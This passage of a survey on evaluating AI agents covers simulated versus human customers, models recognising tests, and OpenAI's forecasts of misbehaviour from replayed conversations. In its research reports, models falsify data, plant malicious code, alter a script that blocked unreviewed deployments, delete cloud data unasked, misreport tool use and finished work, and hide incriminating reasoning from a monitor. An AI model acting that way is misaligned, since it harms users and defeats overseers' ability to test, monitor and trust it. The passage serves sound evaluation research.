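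Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so repeating those tasks with the same simulator would also have produced some successes. Chance is a poor explanation for the 21-point shortfall on the moderate tasks, although there were only three of them. They had scored 60%, below GPT-4o's average of 67.8% over all the retail tasks, so their scores would tend to rise on repeat runs, if anything.

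The error also depended on who the customer was:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
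| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

A company that tested only with the simulator would have predicted the average for speakers of Standard American English almost exactly but overestimated the average for speakers of African American Vernacular English by more than 10 points. The difference between the dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the study included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. With them, the agent more often chose the right action but filled in the wrong details.

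Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. The agent served Indian participants nearly as well as young speakers of Standard American English, but the simulator's predictions had a much larger calibration error for Indian participants.

An agent's score on a benchmark with simulated customers also depends on which model plays the customer. Over all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, which could account for part of the difference.

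### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose language models playing the customer, at up to 77.8%.

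The two kinds of customer talk differently. These are some of the figures for GPT-4o as the simulator:

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain polite language | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Seshadri and colleagues found the same tendencies in their data. Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite words about twice as often.

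How much information simulated customers give probably matters more than how polite they are. A simulated customer often opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one may ask for help with a return and give only a first name. The agent then has to work out what is missing and ask for it, which it never had to do in the simulation.

Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) give an example in *VISTA* of how a simulated user can hide an agent's fault by oversharing. They tested a shopping agent with two simulated users that both wanted to return an item. The first found its order number by clicking through the shop's login and account pages, picked up other account details on the way, and gave them to the agent unasked. The agent completed the return. The second could fetch its order data directly, and when the agent asked for an order number, it gave only the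 number. The agent then concluded that the order didn't exist, when it should have asked a further question to verify the account.

A better language model is not necessarily a better imitation of a customer. Zhou and colleagues combined six scores out of 100 into an index, with four for conversational behaviour, one for how well the simulator predicts success at each level of difficulty, and one for how closely its ratings of the agent match people's. For a behaviour that occurs at rate *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, the score is

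100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

so GPT-4o's politeness earns about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 overall, against 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with each other. The small GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

Most testers want a simulator to predict how often an agent will succeed. In this study, GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points, while separate groups of people differed by 8.1. By that measure, one simulator predicted outcomes nearly as well as another group of people would have, even though its conversation was very different from theirs. The difference in behaviour between simulators and people is therefore better established than any general difference in success rates.

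### How real the human comparison is

Neither study observed actual customers. Participants were paid to play a role from written instructions, which affects what counts as a failure. Seshadri and colleagues judged who was responsible in 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human participants. They found the agent alone at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They found the customer alone at fault in 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people.

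Some of those human errors, such as misunderstandings and vague requests, would also happen in a real shop. Others, such as forgetting part of the script, would not, because real customers have no script. Real customers may also be angrier, or more willing to spend time correcting the agent when the money is their own. The figures from human participants are closer to deployment performance than the simulated ones, but they are still estimates.

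τ-bench's automatic grading also often disagreed with people's judgments. Zhou and colleagues' participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Participants may have overlooked a wrong entry in the database, and the program may have rejected valid solutions or failed to recognise a correct refusal. GPT-5.1 was also a poor substitute for the participants, giving agents considerably higher marks than people did for seeming human and for being worth using again.

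### Simulators trained to act like people

Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or behave like humans. These models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most of the general-purpose models. Agents succeeded less often with these four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the small models' poor grasp of complicated role-playing instructions. One of them, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

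Prompting gave mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about people, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with narrower instructions, such as limiting politeness, which reduced the error for the groups the simulator had represented worst.

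Lu and colleagues built scenarios partly from real customer conversations and let their simulated customer both click through web pages and fetch data directly. Annotators who read its messages to an education company's agent took it for a human more often than they did either of two simpler versions, by 6.3 and 18.7 percentage points. In tests of a shopping agent, a language model counted 79 distinct faults exposed by the full version, against 69 and 64 for the simpler ones. Neither result measures how well the simulated customer predicts an agent's success with real customers.

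*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a user simulator that is trained on human conversations and then, through reinforcement learning, to show 13 realistic patterns of behaviour at suitable moments. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to one simulator. But the nine user models were also simulators, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with real people.

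For now, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking and main conclusions hold. This seems sensible if the people resemble the agent's eventual users. For example, a check with only young speakers of Standard American English would have missed most of the errors in the table of groups above.

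### Whether models can recognise a test

A simulated setting can also mislead evaluators because the model recognises it as a simulation. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it held this belief, good test results would be very weak evidence of how it would behave in deployment.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish many tests from real use, and some mention unprompted that they may be in a test. It is less settled whether recognizing a test causes them to behave differently, and this question matters most for the test's value.

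The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to show it transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which is which. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study by Needham and colleagues of how models tell the two apart. The models' judgements of whether a scenario was authentic correlated strongly with people's, and one giveaway was vocabulary specific to evaluations.

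Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. A language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights chosen so that the sum is high for test prompts and low for real ones. If the probe sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds, even if the model's answers don't reveal it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that such probes separated test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B and also classified existing safety tests as tests.

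*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared probes of a range of open models with the models' own answers, and the probes were better at distinguishing tests from real use in nearly every case. This doesn't establish that the models hold anything like a belief that they are being tested. Test prompts tend to differ from real ones in wording and format, and a probe may be detecting those differences even if the model doesn't use them.

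Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations at one point in a text into a description in words. Anthropic applied it to a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model for emotional support. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the autoencoder's output repeatedly described it as a graded exercise. The model behaved well throughout, declining to make the user's major decisions and pointing the user towards friends and a therapist.

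### What models write about being tested

Many models reason in writing before they act, and testers can count how often that reasoning raises the possibility of a test. The counts vary widely. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the same high setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no voiced awareness in most open-weight models, on scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave.

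That work also examined what makes models recognize a test. Their awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was, and removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated it, even in capable models. So how often a model mentions being tested varies with the prompt, as its other propensities do. Adding detail to the setting may help little if the task remains implausible.

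Some tests have already become unusable because models so often recognize them as tests. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model had shown many clear signs of knowing it was being tested in all three. It expected that the model was also aware in cases where it didn't say so, because the scenarios were so similar.

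If a model's reasoning doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it. These models had learned to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when the context looked like a test. The researchers then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. The experiment shows that the behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't detectably mention testing, but because both models were trained to behave this way, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary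 models.

A short calculation shows why unspoken awareness matters so much. Let *r* be the failure rate in a test, *a* the share of runs in which the model is aware, and *u* the failure rate in the other runs. Aware runs can't contribute fewer than zero failures, so *r* is at least (1 − *a*) × *u*, and therefore

*u* ≤ *r* ÷ (1 − *a*)

In one of Apollo's tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If the model was aware that it was being tested in half of the 10,000 runs, the rate in the unaware runs was at most 0.34%, which is still low. If it was aware in 99% of them and rarely mentioned it, the rate could have been as high as 17%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given the awareness it saw and the few days it had for testing.

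### Whether awareness changes behaviour

To test whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the task the same. The easiest way is to tell the model whether it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model whose output contains a marker that responds strongly to evaluation framing. The marker became more frequent when the system prompt said the scenario was an evaluation, and almost disappeared when the prompt said it was not. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. But such statements also give the model new information about what its users want, so a change in behaviour may have other causes.

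Activation steering avoids changing the text. If **h** is the model's activation at some layer and **v** is a direction associated with tests, the researcher replaces **h** with

**h** + λ**v**

as the model runs. A positive λ makes the activations more like those during a test, and a negative λ makes them less so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering towards the test side made models voice awareness more, though by an amount that depended heavily on the model and the layer.

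Two results from Anthropic's models are consistent with the concern that awareness of being tested makes a model look safer than it is. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing some of the features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model say far less often that it was being tested, and increased misaligned behaviour. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in Claude Mythos Preview, especially in how readily the model cooperated with misuse.

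Experiments on open models give a less consistent picture. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, named after the tendency of people to change their behaviour under observation, steered several models both ways. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that three of them carried out in realistic scenarios:

| Model | No steering | Towards awareness | Away from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
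| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |

As feared, Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when steered away from awareness of being tested. QwQ and Distill-Qwen instead became more compliant when steered towards it. A model may comply more often when it treats a scenario as a harmless exercise, and the test then overstates how dangerous the model is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards tests raised the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers, by 7.5 percentage points, and that steering it towards deployment lowered the rate by the same amount. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so the effect sizes may not carry over, but the results show that awareness does not always make models behave better.

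Another weakness of steering experiments, whatever their result, is that the direction **v** may overlap with the one that controls refusals, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out. Steering would then change awareness and safety together without either causing the other. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* checked its result against random directions, which had no such effect. This rules out general disruption of the model as the cause, but not an overlap with refusal. In Qwen3, steering either way raised harmful compliance, though only slightly one way, and some of the increase may be a side effect of the steering itself.

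A model's awareness that it is being tested may not be a sign of scheming. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b using features related to sycophancy, or telling people what they seem to want to hear. This raised awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. If a model is mainly trying to give testers what they seem to expect, it could behave well in a test that appears to reward caution and badly in one that appears to invite misconduct. That would explain why awareness can improve or worsen behavior without any plan to deceive.

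The developers' reports on recent models suggest a smaller effect, but their evidence is weaker. Anthropic describes the behavioural effects of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as "only modest", even though the model mentions tests much more often than its predecessors and its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI found 53% fewer severe flags for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed coding tasks. The reduction was about 57% when it excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unvoiced awareness still could, because the remaining tasks may include some in which a model noticed the test without saying so.

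Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos 5.1's activations describes two kinds of case. In some, the model apparently recognised a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others, it apparently recognised that a scenario was fake and offered an opening for an unauthorised action, but took the action anyway. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how common either pattern is.

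The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Other language models simulated everything outside the exercise environment. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra acted out of bounds in 60 of 499 samples, for example by trying to slip malicious code into somebody else's open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it has correctly recognised as fake, those 60 samples are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But the institute notes that other developers' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated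 before acting out of bounds, and a model that makes that mistake could behave in deployment as it did in the test.

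## Forecasts from replayed traffic, checked after release

A developer about to release a new model usually has millions of people's conversations with the old one. The developer can replay these to the new model instead of inventing users or tasks, and after release can compare the results with what the model did in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at OpenAI for several models in the GPT-5 series. Most of their evidence comes from chat, but they also tried the method on coding agents.

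### From an old conversation to a forecast

Call the model awaiting release X and the model already in use Y. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next response to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
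4. Fix a grading prompt for every kind of misbehaviour on the list and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After releasing X, apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for the simulated deployment in which X answers prefixes from Y's conversations. For a given kind of misbehaviour, *r*(X → Y) is its rate in the simulation and *r*(X) is its rate when people use X. They forecast that the two rates will be equal.

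Take hateful content and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.2, had produced it in 17.9 of every 100,000 responses. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, the grader flagged 25.1 per 100,000, so *r*(5.4 → 5.2) = 25.1. After release, the same grader flagged 39.0 per 100,000 in real conversations, so *r*(5.4) = 39.0. The error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

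39.0 ÷ 25.1 ≈ 1.6

The forecast correctly predicted an increase but got its size wrong. A forecast of no change would have had an error of 2.2.

### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The first of these four deployments only supplied prefixes, which left three launches to forecast. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour on the list, 11 were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the final response in each conversation.

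All these conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out traffic from the API, through which other companies build products on the models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the launch. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The team therefore made the main forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

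After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their comparisons. One was in the forecasts they had derived from OpenAI's older tests. The other was a copying error that listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made the new method look better than it was, and the results below use the corrected figures.

### Up or down

OpenAI's older tests use difficult prompts taken from past conversations in which a model misbehaved. If a new model fails more of them than its predecessor, a developer might expect it to misbehave more in use. These tests cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, all of them disallowed content.

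Across the three launches, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these nine kinds changed by at least 1.5 times. Deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). The one miss was sexual content, which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 when the simulation had pointed to a fall. (The forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 forecasts alone. For that launch, the counts were 4 of 4 and 2 of 4.)

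Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores tied at zero, and Williams and colleagues counted a tie as a wrong prediction. That seems fair, because a test on which every model scores zero gives no warning. But without the ties, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and replayed traffic in 9 of 10, so the large gap in percentages comes from a few cases.

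Neither method did well on smaller changes. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 9 of 14.

### How large the rates would be

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly exact to useless. The table lists rates per 100,000 responses for seven of the 20 kinds, then the forecast's error and the error from assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

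| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
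| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method worked best in the first row, where the rate of lying about tools tripled and the forecast matched the new rate almost exactly. The forecast in the last row would have badly misled a developer, because it predicted a sharp fall and the rate more than tripled.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change. To test it, they scored how surprising the outcome was under each forecast. If *K* of *N* real responses show the behaviour, a forecast *p* scores

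−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

and lower is better. Deployment simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average was slightly worse, with a *p*-value of 0.66, so the hypothesis got no support. This average gives most weight to common behaviours. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation, and lying about tools counted almost as heavily for it.

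Two other summary figures look better than they are. Over all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and mostly stay that way from one model to the next, so the previous model's rates can also correlate strongly with the new ones. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 gave about the same median error.

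Williams and colleagues reply that the forecasts were better where it mattered. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8, compared with 3 of the other 9. A developer does mostly want warning of a change. However, selecting cases with large changes guarantees that the assumption of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 each time. A developer also can't identify those cases before release and has only the predicted changes to go on. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of those eight the real rate moved in the opposite direction.

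Harassment, one of those three, shows that the method works better when simulations are compared with each other. A simulation of GPT-5.2 had estimated 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0, and the simulation of GPT-5.4 estimated 36.5 when the real rate was 63.4. Both estimates were too low by a similar factor, so comparing them removes the bias they share and correctly suggests that harassment would change little. The direction results above use this kind of comparison, which OpenAI has since adopted for its system cards.

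The comparison with rates estimated from the difficult prompts is harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues converted test scores into rates by fitting a line for each kind of misbehaviour to the results of three earlier models. A line fitted to three points is unreliable, and for non-violent crime it gave 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4. The simulation beat these estimates for 6 of the 9 kinds, with a *p*-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because the correction came after they had seen the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the launch, beat the estimates registered at that time for 7 of the 9 kinds, but with a *p*-value of 0.13.

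### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation treats the same conversations differently from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, giving *r*(5.4 → 5.4). The total error then splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4) ÷ *r*(5.4 → 5.2) = [*r*(5.4) ÷ *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ *r*(5.4 → 5.2)]

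Within each bracket, the model is the same. Only the environment differs in the first bracket, and only the source of the conversations differs in the second, where the environment is always simulated. If one factor is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel, so a forecast can be good despite two errors.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment alone must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 divided by 2.5).

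In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Because this behaviour depends on the browser, an imperfect copy of the tools could easily suppress it. More generally, Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. Tools whose results depend on the outside world are a more lasting problem.

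The changed mix of conversations mattered less than Williams and colleagues had expected, but these launches were an easy case because the models succeeded each other within months in the same product, and most users presumably kept using it much as before. A model that can do a new kind of work would draw new requests, and they warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would work for such a model.

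### Rates that move between launches

Step 5 treats a model's rate of misbehaviour as one number, but the rate changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each deployment and between neighbouring deployments. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a deployment than it changed from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only among the quarter of kinds that varied most.

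Some of this drift comes from OpenAI, which updates system prompts and makes other adjustments while a model is in service, so the comparison can't show how much is due to users. Whatever its cause, the drift limits how useful any forecast can be, because even a perfect forecast for one fortnight may be wrong a month later. The check on GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after its launch.

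Williams and colleagues drew the conversation prefixes they replayed from a long period to even out seasonal differences, such as school holidays. They now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had listed

The method only gives rates for behaviours on the list, so it includes an audit to look for others. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over this period, calculator hacking. When they later ran the audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, they found this behaviour, so a developer using the method at the time would probably have caught it before release. The earlier model didn't do it, so the conversations being replayed contained no examples, which shows that replaying old conversations can reveal new behaviour in a new model.

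This one success involved a fairly common behaviour, and the audit's general sensitivity is unknown. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate what this rules out by assuming that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allow for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, which brings the total chance of missing one to 5%. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has tested the assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

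### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gathered real conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated conversations in which GPT-5.2 answered prefixes from its own earlier conversations, and a range of conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it.

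| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (bug fixing) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

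The conventional tests all scored between 98.9% and 100% in the first column. The classifier mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first two rows match partly because a simulated conversation is real up to its last response, which is the method's advantage over an invented scenario. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a newer model, continuing a conversation that another model began, would treat it as odd.

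The simulated rates are also slightly lower than the real ones. One participant in the discussion below the forum post attributes this to tools, saying that a model is more likely to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, both in real use and in simulation. If that is right, the simulation may have left out some of the unexpected events that occur in real use.

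### Replaying a coding agent's work

Replaying an agent is harder because its next response may involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files, services and the results of earlier calls. The developer can rarely restore all of these. Connecting the unreleased agent to live systems would make the replay realistic, but the agent could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a language model play the part of the tools. They used roughly 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees, all from cases in which they could recover the code as it stood at the time. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 continued it, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

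- **The original session.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. This also reproduces temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The code, in a container.** The simulator can run commands on the files as they were and report the real output.
- **A database of past tool calls.** It shows what a given tool's replies usually look like.
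- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested how realistic the simulations were by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picking the one it judged to be real. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%. If the judge recognises the real run in a share *d* of pairs and guesses in the rest, it picks the simulated run (1 − *d*) ÷ 2 of the time. Under this assumption, it recognised the real run in 77% of pairs without the aids and in 1% with all four.

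The strength of this evidence depends on the judge. Williams and colleagues alternately improved the simulator's prompt and the judge's prompt over eight rounds, so they tuned the final simulator against this judge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook simulated runs for real ones 42% of the time. By the same simple model, it recognised the real run in 16% of pairs. The models and sessions also differed, so the stronger judge may not be the only reason for the drop.

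A convincing run does not guarantee an accurate rate of misbehaviour, so the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions. OpenAI describes the resulting rates as just about within the error bars of the real ones. This replay tests the environment, which had caused the largest errors in chat. The study also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but it did not compare that forecast, or any other for agents, with behaviour after release.

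The aids are weakest when a new agent departs from the old one's path, because the record of the original session is then of little use and the simulator has to generate more of the world without it. A new kind of failure is likely to involve such a departure. The simulation also covers only one turn, so it cannot capture the accumulated mistakes that Cuadron and Gupta studied. However, preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

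### Later forecasts in system cards

OpenAI used replayed conversations in the GPT-5.5 system card, before the study appeared, and has continued to do so with later models. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and about 30% fewer responses that misrepresent finished work. The environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, although several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

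According to the same card, OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed its simulation so much since the previous card. A developer can check a forecast fairly only if it keeps the measurement fixed until the results are in, but a team that is improving its tools every few months has a good reason to change the measurement sooner.

There is one partial check for agents. In replayed Codex sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. The similarity is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures for either increase. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes forecasting easier than using only an older model's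 sessions.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 Codex tasks with both the new GPT-6 Astra model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol 73, a 53% reduction. Flags for searching for credentials became more common, against the general trend. In one flagged case, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from unreviewed code, and Astra altered the script that blocked such deployments. An invented test might not have included that safeguard or such an urgent request.

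The Astra results also show two ways replay may become less reliable as models improve. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison is rough because several models produced the original sessions, but the gap is much wider than in the chat results. The flags also depend on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra's reasoning contained less evidence for the monitor to detect.

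### Forecasts from public conversations

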